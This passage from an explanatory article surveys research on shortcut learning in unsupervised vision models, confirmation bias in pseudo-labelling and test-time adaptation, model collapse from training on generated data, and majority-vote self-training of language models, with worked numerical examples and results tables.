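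Older safeguards are still competitive. In Das and Chaudhari's comparison of medium-sized networks trained for 400 passes through ImageNet, their final method scored 76.7 percent and a variant of LeJEPA scored 75.7. DINO and iBOT, two earlier methods that rely on the kind of heuristics LeJEPA was meant to replace, scored 78.2 and 79.8.

### Why avoiding collapse does not avoid shortcuts

All of these defences require representations to vary between pictures, but none specifies what should vary. Suppose a network trained on the photographs of foxes and hares represents only details of the background, such as the texture of the snow. Two views of one photograph would have matching representations because they share a background, and different photographs would have different ones. The representations could even be stretched to form a perfect Gaussian. The loss would be very low, but a classifier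 built on these representations couldn't tell a fox from a hare.

A shortcut is a feature that helps reduce the training loss but isn't what the user's task depends on. DeepCluster learned some shortcuts. When Caron and colleagues trained it on colour pictures, most of the filters in its first layer responded only to colour, which does little to identify an object, so they removed colour from the input. Some filters in the last layer still responded to photographic style, such as a blurred background.

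Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, created a shortcut by adding handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs, with the same digit in both views of a photograph. As they increased the number of different handwritten digits, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. The same change had little effect on a network trained with ImageNet's labels.

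The fewer different digits there are, the more a network can lower its loss by learning about objects. In a batch of 1,024 photographs with only four different digits, each photograph shares its digit with about 255 others. A network that represents only the digit can't distinguish between these photographs, so its loss is at least roughly log 256, or about 5.5, and learning about objects would lower it. If every photograph has a different digit, the digit alone can bring the loss close to zero, so the network gains little from learning about objects.

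Better optimisation doesn't solve this problem. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* why minimising the contrastive loss doesn't in general stop a network from ignoring useful features. Making the pictures harder to tell apart can change which features the network learns, but it often learns one feature better and another worse. Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* that a network can discard features and still have a loss very close to the minimum.

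### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

Researchers who knew what to look for had added the digits. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted, in models that people already use. Their study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect is a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues.

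Kauffmann and colleagues explain why an unsupervised model gives two pictures similar representations, since such models often don't produce a class to explain. They measure similarity by the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two representations and adds the results. Their method, BiLRP, divides this total among pairs of regions, with one region from each picture.

Suppose a model represents an X-ray by a single number, 1 × (lung pattern) + 3 × (printed text), and both features have a value of 1 in each of two X-rays. Each representation is then 1 + 3 = 4, and their similarity, measured as their product, is 4 × 4 = 16. Of that 16, 1 comes from the lung patterns, 6 from multiplying each X-ray's lung pattern by the other's text, and 9 from the text in both X-rays, which is more than half of the total.

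In a real network, BiLRP works backwards through many layers. At each layer, it divides the score of every pair of units among the pairs in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. The output shows the two pictures with lines connecting the regions that made them similar. The method doesn't require labels or a prior suspicion about what is wrong, but a person still has to judge whether the connected regions are relevant.

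### X-rays, trucks and fish

Kauffmann and colleagues' medical example imitates the beginning of a pandemic, when few scans of the new disease are available. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. They used PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions, to turn the X-rays into representations, then trained a simple classifier on these with labels for COVID-19.

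The classifier's accuracy on test images, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6 percent. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was 75.2 percent, and it labeled 40 percent of the healthy GitHub patients as COVID-19 cases (10 of only 25). BiLRP showed that the similarity between COVID-19 images came largely from text and other annotations on the scans. The healthy NIH images had their own typical marks in the upper right corner. Healthy GitHub images lacked those marks, which explains why the classifier often mistook them for COVID-19 images.

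This shows that the classifier inherited a shortcut from the representation, but not how much the unsupervised training contributed to the error. Almost all the healthy training images came from the NIH and all the COVID-19 images came from GitHub, so any model that could recognise the source could use it to tell the two classes apart. Kauffmann and colleagues also didn't report results for a fully supervised model on this task.

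In their tests on ImageNet, Kauffmann and colleagues compared a supervised model with three unsupervised ones. CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from altered views of the same picture. SimCLR avoids collapse by contrasting views of different pictures, and Barlow Twins by reducing redundancy between the dimensions of its representations. All the networks had the same basic design. The researchers trained classifiers on the networks' representations to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

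When comparing two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity score to a text logo in the lower left corner, and the SimCLR and Barlow Twins scores to the truck itself. For pictures of people holding fish, all three unsupervised models responded mainly to the person. To test whether this affected accuracy, Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck picture. For fish, they kept only the pictures with people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped identify the fish. The table gives accuracy in percent.

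| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The types of mistakes fit the explanations. With the logo added, 55 percent of the CLIP classifier's errors were other trucks labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15 percent for the other models. In images of fish with people, more than 70 percent of the errors by SimCLR and Barlow Twins were guesses of one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55 percent for the supervised model.

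Neither SimCLR nor Barlow Twins had collapsed, since both supported more than 80 percent accuracy on the original fish. But accuracy with Barlow Twins fell by 7.5 points, the largest drop in the table.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the models' built-in biases, which depend on the design of the network and its training task. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match random crops of the same picture. A person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops and is enough to match them, so training does little to make the network represent the fish as well. A logo in the corner is often missing from one of the crops, which is probably why these two models ignore it. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps with that.

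The contrast between CLIP and the other two models suggests that the training task matters, but CLIP also trained on different pictures, so the effect of the task can't be completely separated from that of the data. The supervised model is an imperfect comparison too, because it trained on ImageNet's labels, which include these trucks and fish. Its accuracy also fell on pictures of fish without people, from 86.2 to 81.9 percent, a larger drop than Barlow Twins had. Still, if a preference for people comes from the cropping, more pictures of the same kind would not remove it.

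### Anomaly detection

Shortcuts also affect anomaly detectors, which are models that look for unusual items. A factory has many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, so a detector usually learns from the good ones alone and scores each new picture by how much it differs from them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector, D2Neighbors, whose score is roughly the squared distance, pixel by pixel, to the most similar training pictures. They used MVTec-AD, a public collection of industrial images, and kept the five products on which the detector did well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

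To explain the detector's scores, the researchers added a step that converts each picture into a sum of wave patterns and then back into pixels. This doesn't change the detector's output, but it lets the explanation method divide each score between fine and coarse detail. Much of the score came from the defects, but an appreciable part came from fine detail in irrelevant places, such as the grain of the wood or the bristles of a toothbrush.

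A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. In a hypothetical example, a scratch changes 100 of them by 1 each, which adds 100 to the squared distance from the training picture. If random noise also changes every number by about 0.03, it adds 150,528 × 0.0009, or about 135. A good product then scores about 135 and a scratched one about 235, so a threshold of 185 separates them.

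If better software removes the noise from new pictures but not from the stored training pictures, the contribution of noise falls by about half, to 68. The scratched product then scores 168, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses it. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement from the institute where several of the researchers work, also stresses that less noise can make an anomaly detector miss defects.

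Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing only the software that shrinks the pictures before analysis. The original version kept some pixels and dropped the rest, leaving jagged fine detail, while the new one smoothed the picture. After the change, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the five products, for versions of D2Neighbors that add up differences in different ways and for PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network. The last two columns show the results after a repair that blurs every picture before training and testing.

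| Detector | Original | New resizing | Original, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, plain differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The first three rows are in the order we would expect from the invented example. Without squaring, the noise adds about 4,500 and the scratch only 100. With fourth powers, the noise adds about 0.1. Here the built-in preference is the distance formula, which gives a pixel of wood grain the same weight as a pixel of a crack. A network trained with labels could learn to filter out irrelevant detail, but D2Neighbors cannot learn this from good products alone.

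PatchCore's performance fell much more on toothbrushes than it did on average, from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing made the thin bent hairs that mark a defective brush too faint for PatchCore's features to pick up.

### Removing a shortcut from the model

Blurring repaired all four detectors and also improved PatchCore on the original pictures. For CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing five or ten channels raised accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5 to 85.0 percent and left accuracy on the original pictures about the same. When they removed 20, both figures fell to 81.2 percent. They recommend repairing the shared model instead of each classifier built on it, because otherwise every new user has to find and fix the same fault. BIFOLD calls CLIP and similar models "a single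 point of failure" for this reason.

These repairs depend on someone knowing what is irrelevant. Removing sensitivity to text makes sense for recognising trucks but would be a mistake for reading road signs. Blurring works when the defects are larger than the noise, but it could hide a hairline crack. Kauffmann and colleagues tested removing channels only on CLIP and the trucks. They did not repair PubMedCLIP, so its false alarms for COVID-19 remain unsolved.

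The fish are probably a harder case. Removing the channels that respond to people would make the model worse at the many tasks where people matter. It also wouldn't supply the missing information about fish, which the model would have to learn from labels or a different training task.

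## Training on the model's own predictions

Experts would need a long time to label enough photographs to teach a network about fish. Pseudo-labelling tries to get by with a few labels. A model learns from a small labelled set, predicts a class for every unlabelled example, trains on its most confident predictions, and then predicts again. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, write the loss for one unlabelled example as

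loss = −log p(ŷ) if p(ŷ) is above t, otherwise 0

where ŷ is the class with the highest predicted probability and t is a confidence threshold. FixMatch, a widely used method, sets t at 0.95. It takes its pseudo-labels from lightly altered pictures and trains the model to predict the same labels for heavily altered versions.

### One wrong label, alone and among others

In the earlier example, a model gives a picture of a fox on snow a probability of 0.60 of being a hare. If the threshold is low enough, "hare" becomes the pseudo-label. The model computes the probability p from a score called the logit, z = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 here. The loss, −log p, has a slope of −(1 − p) with respect to z. If training adjusts only this picture's logit, with a learning rate of 1, each step therefore adds 1 − p to z. The first step adds 0.40 and raises the probability of "hare" to 0.69, and the next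 two raise it to 0.75 and 0.80.

The numbers would be the same for a real hare that started at 0.60, because the calculation uses only the model's prediction. Training on an isolated example can make the model more confident in its answer but can't change the answer.

A real model uses the same parameters for every picture, so training on one picture changes its predictions for others. Let the logit for "hare" be a × ears + b × snow, where ears is 1 for long ears and −1 for short ones, and snow is 1 for snow and 0 for grass. With a = 1 and b = 1.4, the fox on snow has a logit of 0.4, which gives "hare" a probability of 0.60, as before. A fox on grass has a logit of −1, which gives "hare" a probability of 0.27, so its pseudo-label, "fox", is correct.

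If the model takes one step on the fox on snow together with ten foxes on grass, again with a learning rate of 1, the wrong label lowers a by 0.40 and raises b by 0.40, but each correct label raises a by 0.27. The step ends with a = 3.29 and b = 1.80. The model now gives the fox on snow a probability of only 0.18 of being a hare, so its next pseudo-label will be right.

If the other ten pictures also show foxes on snow, they have the same wrong label, and all eleven move the parameters in the same direction. After one step, the probability of "hare" exceeds 0.999 for all of them. Self-training can therefore correct scattered mistakes and entrench systematic ones. Theoretical guarantees for it depend on assumptions about which kind of mistake the model makes.

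### Confirmation bias with few labels

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how much damage wrong pseudo-labels do. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and kept the labels of only 500 or 4,000 pictures. They trained a 13-layer network on the labelled pictures for 10 passes, then on all the pictures for 400. After each pass, they replaced every pseudo-label with the network's latest prediction. The table gives the percentage of 5,000 other pictures that the network misclassified, with plain pseudo-labelling and with two safeguards.

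| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

Networks trained on the labelled pictures alone had error rates of 43.6 percent with 500 labels and 19.3 percent with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling was therefore a clear improvement with 4,000 labels but seems to have done harm with 500, though the comparison is rough because those networks had somewhat different settings and test pictures. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's confidence in its wrong predictions rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling, and that both safeguards reduced it.

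All of these runs used soft labels, which give the model's full list of probabilities, such as 0.60 for "hare" and 0.40 for "fox", instead of only the top class. A step on an isolated logit is the label minus the current prediction. If the two are equal, the step is zero, so an uncertain guess doesn't become certain by itself.

But the network also learns very little from labels that match its current predictions. Arazo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for uncertain predictions and another for using some classes more than others, which keeps the network from putting every picture in one class. The results depend heavily on the balance between the two. When they made the first penalty five times as strong as usual and the second an eighth as strong, the error with 500 labels was 84 percent, close to the 90 percent expected from random guessing. The second penalty also assumes that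 the classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10 but often not of other datasets.

Mixup blends two pictures and their labels. If a fox wrongly labelled "hare" makes up 70 percent of a blend and a truck makes up 30 percent, the target is 0.7 "hare" and 0.3 "truck". The proportions and pairings keep changing, so the network can't simply memorise one label for each picture, and it becomes less confident in general. This weakens the effect of a wrong pseudo-label without identifying it.

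Setting a minimum number of true labels per batch addresses a different problem. With 500 labels and batches of 100 pictures, a batch contains only about one true label, so the loss depends mostly on how well the network fits the pseudo-labels. Raising the minimum to 16 ensures that the network regularly trains on correct labels. Raising it further to 64 increased the error from 13.7 to 19.4 percent, perhaps because the network then saw the same 500 pictures too often.

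These safeguards don't always work. A different network design, a Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.5 percent when trained with both safeguards and 500 labels. According to Arazo and colleagues, the network fitted wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn the true ones properly. Random colour changes and switching off a tenth of the network's units at random during training together reduced the error to 10.9 percent.

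A confidence threshold such as FixMatch's would exclude the fox at 0.60, but not a wrong label to which the model assigns a probability of 0.99. Such confident mistakes become more common as the task gets harder. Wang and colleagues trained FixMatch on photographs of birds with labels for 15 percent of them. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, accuracy fell for both the pseudo-labels and the test pictures. Their alternative has no threshold and pulls each picture's representation towards those of a group of pictures with the same pseudo-label. Pictures with a wrong label usually resemble the rest of the group less, so they have less influence.

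Wrong pseudo-labels probably do most of their damage early in training. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) tested FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch, on points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. In runs of 200 iterations, training corrected few of the wrong pseudo-labels after the first 25 iterations. Briefly adding pseudo-labels from k-means clustering helped most at the very start of training.

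They then applied this to real photographs. Because k-means would work badly on raw pixels, their method clusters representations from self-supervised training, which doesn't use the model's own class predictions and so avoids this kind of confirmation bias. The method spreads the labels of a few well-chosen pictures through the clusters and uses them as the first pseudo-labels, which it later drops. It beat the baseline by an average of 7 percent across four data sets.

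People can also reinforce their own mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Learning without feedback*, an article on the research of neuroscientist Franziska Bröker, gives the example of a child who thinks woolly animals are sheep. The child calls a woolly goat a sheep, nobody objects, and the belief gets stronger. Bröker's research suggests that learning without feedback helps when a person's understanding already fits the task and can hurt when it doesn't. In line with this, studies of motor skills found that performance can decline if feedback stops early in practice, but holds up or improves if feedback stops later, once the learner's predictions are more accurate. Radiologists also get structured feedback early in their careers and less later, and experience without feedback doesn't reliably make people more expert.

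### Entropy minimisation after deployment

A model that someone has already trained and deployed may meet pictures unlike its training data, for example because of fog or a dirty lens. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model to the new pictures without labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced an influential way to do this, which minimises the entropy of the predictions:

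entropy = −(sum over classes of p × log p)

The entropy of a prediction is its loss when the prediction itself is used as the soft label. If training held that label fixed, the step would be zero, as in the example above. In Tent, the label changes with the prediction, so training can lower the entropy by making the prediction more confident. For the fox on snow, with the same unit steps on the logit, the probability of "hare" rises from 0.60 to 0.62, 0.65 and then 0.68. Training on the hard label "hare" also raises this probability, but faster.

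Wang and colleagues point out that a model can trivially minimise the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the top class. Tent therefore adapts to whole batches and adjusts only parameters that every picture shares. It first normalises the network's internal values, re-centring and rescaling them using the average and standard deviation of each batch. Then it adjusts a scale and a shift for each channel of the network to reduce the entropy of the predictions. These scales and shifts make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters.

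On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the error was 49.9 percent with normalisation alone and 44.0 percent with Tent. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced the error from 40.8 to 17.3 percent and Tent reduced it to 14.3 percent, so most of the improvement came from normalisation. Tent increased the error on a harder change. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3 percent of house numbers in street photographs before Tent and 79.8 percent after it.

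The original argument for minimising entropy was that confident predictions are more often right, so strengthening them should help. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by taking a set of noisy ImageNet pictures and removing the 45 percent that the model initially classified correctly. They ran Tent on the rest and measured accuracy on other noisy pictures. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent when they removed nothing. It rose by 7.9 percent even when they also removed every picture whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses.

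The model was wrong about every picture it adapted to, yet adapting to them improved its predictions for others. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from shared parameters. Press and colleagues explain it through the model's representations. At first, entropy minimisation gathers the new pictures into tighter clusters close to the average representations of the original training classes. After many more steps, the clusters drift away from those averages and accuracy falls.

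The clusters' silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated they are, rose in more than 98 percent of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. In the second phase, accuracy fell most where the clusters had drifted furthest from the training classes, with a correlation of −0.79. Measuring that drift requires the original training pictures, so someone who has only the deployed model can't do it.

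Press and colleagues offer a substitute that counts how many predictions change class during adaptation, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. Across 23 data sets, it estimated the original model's accuracy with an average error of 5.75 percent. It needs no labels for the new pictures, but calibrating it requires other pictures with known answers.

### Long and skewed streams

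Tent's original tests were too short to show the second phase clearly. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one kind of corruption gradually changes into another, such as fog into snow. They kept the difficulty of each stream roughly constant, so that any decline in accuracy would come from the adaptation. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

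| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalisation only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is a version of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble earlier ones. It still fell far below the unadapted model on the medium and hard streams. Restoring the original parameters every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures, made ETA the best method in the comparison. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters, was the only earlier method with adjustable parameters that stayed above the unadapted model in all these tests. When the network was a vision transformer, however, EATA also fell below the unadapted model, scoring 38.5 percent on the medium stream against 42.0 percent.

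Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because the model adapts again quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 pictures, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The interval between resets doesn't matter much. In a separate test, accuracy was 46.7 percent with resets every 1,000 steps, 46.4 with resets every 2,000, and 42.1 with resets every 125. The size of the network's parameters could in principle be used to predict a drop in accuracy, but Press and colleagues found that it grew steeply only after accuracy had already fallen.

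Many later methods use a second copy of the model, called a teacher, to supply the pseudo-labels. The copy being trained is the student, and after each step the teacher moves slightly towards it:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With the usual β of 0.999, the original parameters still have a weight of 0.37 in the teacher after 1,000 steps, but only 0.00005 after 10,000. The teacher gradually takes on the student's errors, which then appear in the labels used to train the student. Sójka, Masana and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) that averaging therefore only delays the failure. In one of their tests on corrupted ImageNet pictures, the unadapted model scored 18.0 percent and a student with an averaged teacher scored 27.3 percent. When they repeated the pictures 20 times, the student averaged 7.9 percent.

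The proposed remedy is to freeze the teacher. With a frozen teacher, the same student scored 28.8 percent on the normal stream and 31.3 percent on the long one. The teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't grow, and the student can do better than its teacher because the two see differently altered versions of each picture. Across four methods and ten combinations of long stream and batch size, the original versions ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases, compared with 3 of 40 with a frozen teacher.

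Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can learn. It lowered the accuracy of one method, CoTTA, on the long ImageNet stream from 52.8 to 35.4 percent. An averaged teacher may therefore be better if the user knows the stream will be short enough. Sójka and colleagues found that one slowly changing teacher did better than the frozen one after 20 repetitions but much worse after 100.

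Their results also confirm that periodic resetting is hard to beat. With batches of 64 pictures, resetting averaged 53.3 percent over five long streams, compared with 50.4 for the best method with a frozen teacher, 36.4 for the unadapted model, and 17.4 for Tent. But with batches of 10, the best frozen-teacher method scored 48.8 percent and resetting 46.2.

Fixed resets also erase what the model has usefully learned. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They average the logits over a batch, turn the result into probabilities, and calculate the sum of p × log p. With 1,000 classes, this score is −6.9 if all classes are equally likely and 0 if one class has all the probability. When the score exceeds its running average, the program resets the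 layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers if the excess is large.

On the hard streams from the 2023 benchmark, ROID, a strong recent method, reached 22.2 percent accuracy with Lim and colleagues' resets and 15.4 percent with fixed resets. The gap was smaller on the easy streams, at 51.4 percent to 49.7. Lim and colleagues had also tuned their settings on a small part of a hard stream. When they made the corruptions last for random lengths of time, fixed resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on a hard stream, while their own resets raised it from 16.5 to 21.6 percent.

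A high concentration score can be a false alarm if the pictures really come from only a few classes. Self-training should also be harder on such streams, since the labels in a batch all push the model towards the same classes. Normalisation may make this worse by removing what the pictures in a batch have in common, including their class. Sójka and colleagues sorted a ten-class stream by class to varying degrees, and accuracy fell as the sorting became stricter, even with a frozen teacher. But Lim and colleagues found that skewing the classes had almost no effect on a stream with 1,000 classes, where ROID scored 48.6 percent with evenly mixed classes and 48.3 percent with skewed ones. The larger number of classes may explain the difference.

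Information about the original training data, if available, can guide self-training. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that self-training alone did poorly when the new pictures differed greatly from the old ones, because too many pseudo-labels were wrong. Their method stores the average and spread of each class's representations from the original training data. During adaptation, it fits a normal distribution to the new pictures assigned to each class and pulls it towards the stored one. This directly opposes the drift that Press and colleagues later linked to falling accuracy.

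### Refitting a model to its own samples

A model can also generate the examples themselves, such as text or pictures, for its successor to train on. Repeating this can produce model collapse, a loss of variety from one generation to the next. (Some papers on test-time adaptation use the same term for a fall in accuracy or for predicting only a few classes.)

The simplest case is a single normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first generation fits an average and a variance to 100 real data points by maximum likelihood. Each later generation draws 100 points from the previous fit and fits a new average and variance to them. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the points from their own average, which lies closer to them than the true average does. Each fit therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. After 100 generations,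 the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37 percent of the original.

The median run keeps only about 13 percent of the original variance. The 37 percent average is higher because it includes a few runs in which the variance grew by chance. The standard correction, which divides by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance at its original value, but the median still falls to about 36 percent. So random errors also contribute to the loss, and they accumulate because no generation after the first is fitted to the real data.

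Rare items disappear first. If a word makes up one in a thousand words, it has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000 words. If it doesn't appear, a model that estimates probabilities by counting words gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot reappear in later generations.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, reported similar losses in language models. They trained the small model OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set, and trained the next generation on that set. Given a prompt about church architecture, the first generation produced a reasonably relevant continuation, but the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

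They trace the problem to limited samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. These correspond closely to Liang and Klein's estimation, approximation and optimisation errors, but here each generation of models is trained on data that includes the previous generation's errors.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that people don't usually throw away their old data. In some experiments, they replaced the old data with newly generated data in each generation. In others, they kept the old data, so that each model trained on the real data plus everything generated so far. With models of short stories, molecules and pictures of faces, the error grew when they replaced the old data but not when they kept it.

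For a normal distribution, the error stays bounded because the new points at generation t make up only 1/t of the accumulated data. Their random error moves the fitted average 1/t as far and adds 1/t² as much to its expected squared error. These additions sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression, where the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one replaces the data. The table gives the results for the normal distribution.

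| Data for the final fit | Typical error in the average | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real points | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 100 points, after 100 generations of replacement | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 points, accumulated over 100 generations | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 real points | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Keeping the 100 real points prevents the variance from vanishing. But the 9,900 generated points add no information about the real distribution, and the fit is slightly worse than a fit to the real points alone. The typical error would be about a thirteenth as large if all 10,000 points were real.

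Later disagreement is partly about which of these comparisons matters. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies regression models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. It finds that even when only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, larger training sets can stop improving performance, and it calls this collapse too. This result is compatible with a bounded error, since an error can stay bounded without approaching zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argues that the more alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as discarding all the real data.

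Accumulating data also has a practical limit, because training on all of it takes more computing power in each generation. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a compromise in which the data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. If every generation adds the same amount of data, the share of real data in that sample shrinks to about 1 percent by the hundredth generation. Performance on real data declined slowly, rather than rapidly as it did when each generation's data replaced the earlier data.

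## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

In the experiments on model collapse, each model copied whatever its predecessor had generated. A language model can also train selectively on its own answers through reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code. A majority-vote reward doesn't require a known solution, because it compares each answer with the model's most frequent answer.

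### One round of training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use a simple version of this method. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most frequent answer to each problem, ignoring solutions without a readable answer. Solutions that end in the most frequent answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes solutions with an above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

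Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a problem. Four end in 12, three in 15 and one in 20. The solutions ending in 12, the most common answer, each get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the solutions ending in 12 score 0.5 above average and the other four score 0.5 below. If the correct answer is 15, the update makes the three correct solutions less likely, just as it does the one ending in 20. Training with known answers would follow the same steps but reward the solutions ending in 15.

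The method can still help, because a vote is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no wrong answer more than 12 percent of the time. On the other 40, it gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time and the right one 35 percent of the time. A single answer is right 38 percent of the time on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60 percent, even though those answers haven't changed. But the model is now always wrong on the other 40 questions, which it used to get right 35 percent of the time.

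### How a majority grows

He and colleagues work out how far one round of training could move the majority's share of the answers, p. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy, which is the set of probabilities the model gave to its outputs before the round. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best solution multiplies the probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Since the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else, the new share is

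new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the majority's odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each time. The table gives percentages for a question on which the majority answer starts at 40 percent and a rival at 35.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Rival | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| 1 | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 83 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 | 3 |

If the rival is the correct answer, accuracy on this question falls from 35 to 4 percent. The rival loses share at the same rate as the other answers, because they all get a reward of zero.

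The penalty in this calculation is on distance from the latest policy, which changes every round. If it were on distance from the original model instead, repeated training on the same majority with β = 1 would stop at 64 percent. In practice, the penalty barely slows training. The standard runs by He and colleagues don't use one, and adding a penalty on distance from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.005, delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

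### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues state a theorem about what happens when this continues. It assumes that the answer that wins the first vote keeps winning and that its share rises with every update. Under these assumptions, that answer's share converges to 100 percent. In the long run, each update multiplies the combined share of all other answers by e^(−1/β), or 0.37 for β = 1. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training strengthens the preferences that the model already had.

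The two assumptions are too weak for this conclusion. A share that goes from 40 to 45 to 47.5 percent and so on, with each increase half the last, rises forever without passing 50 percent. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction, η, of the distance to the result of a full update. This is enough for the share to reach 100 percent in the limit, but the rate is slower. Near the end, each partial update multiplies the remaining share by

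1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β))

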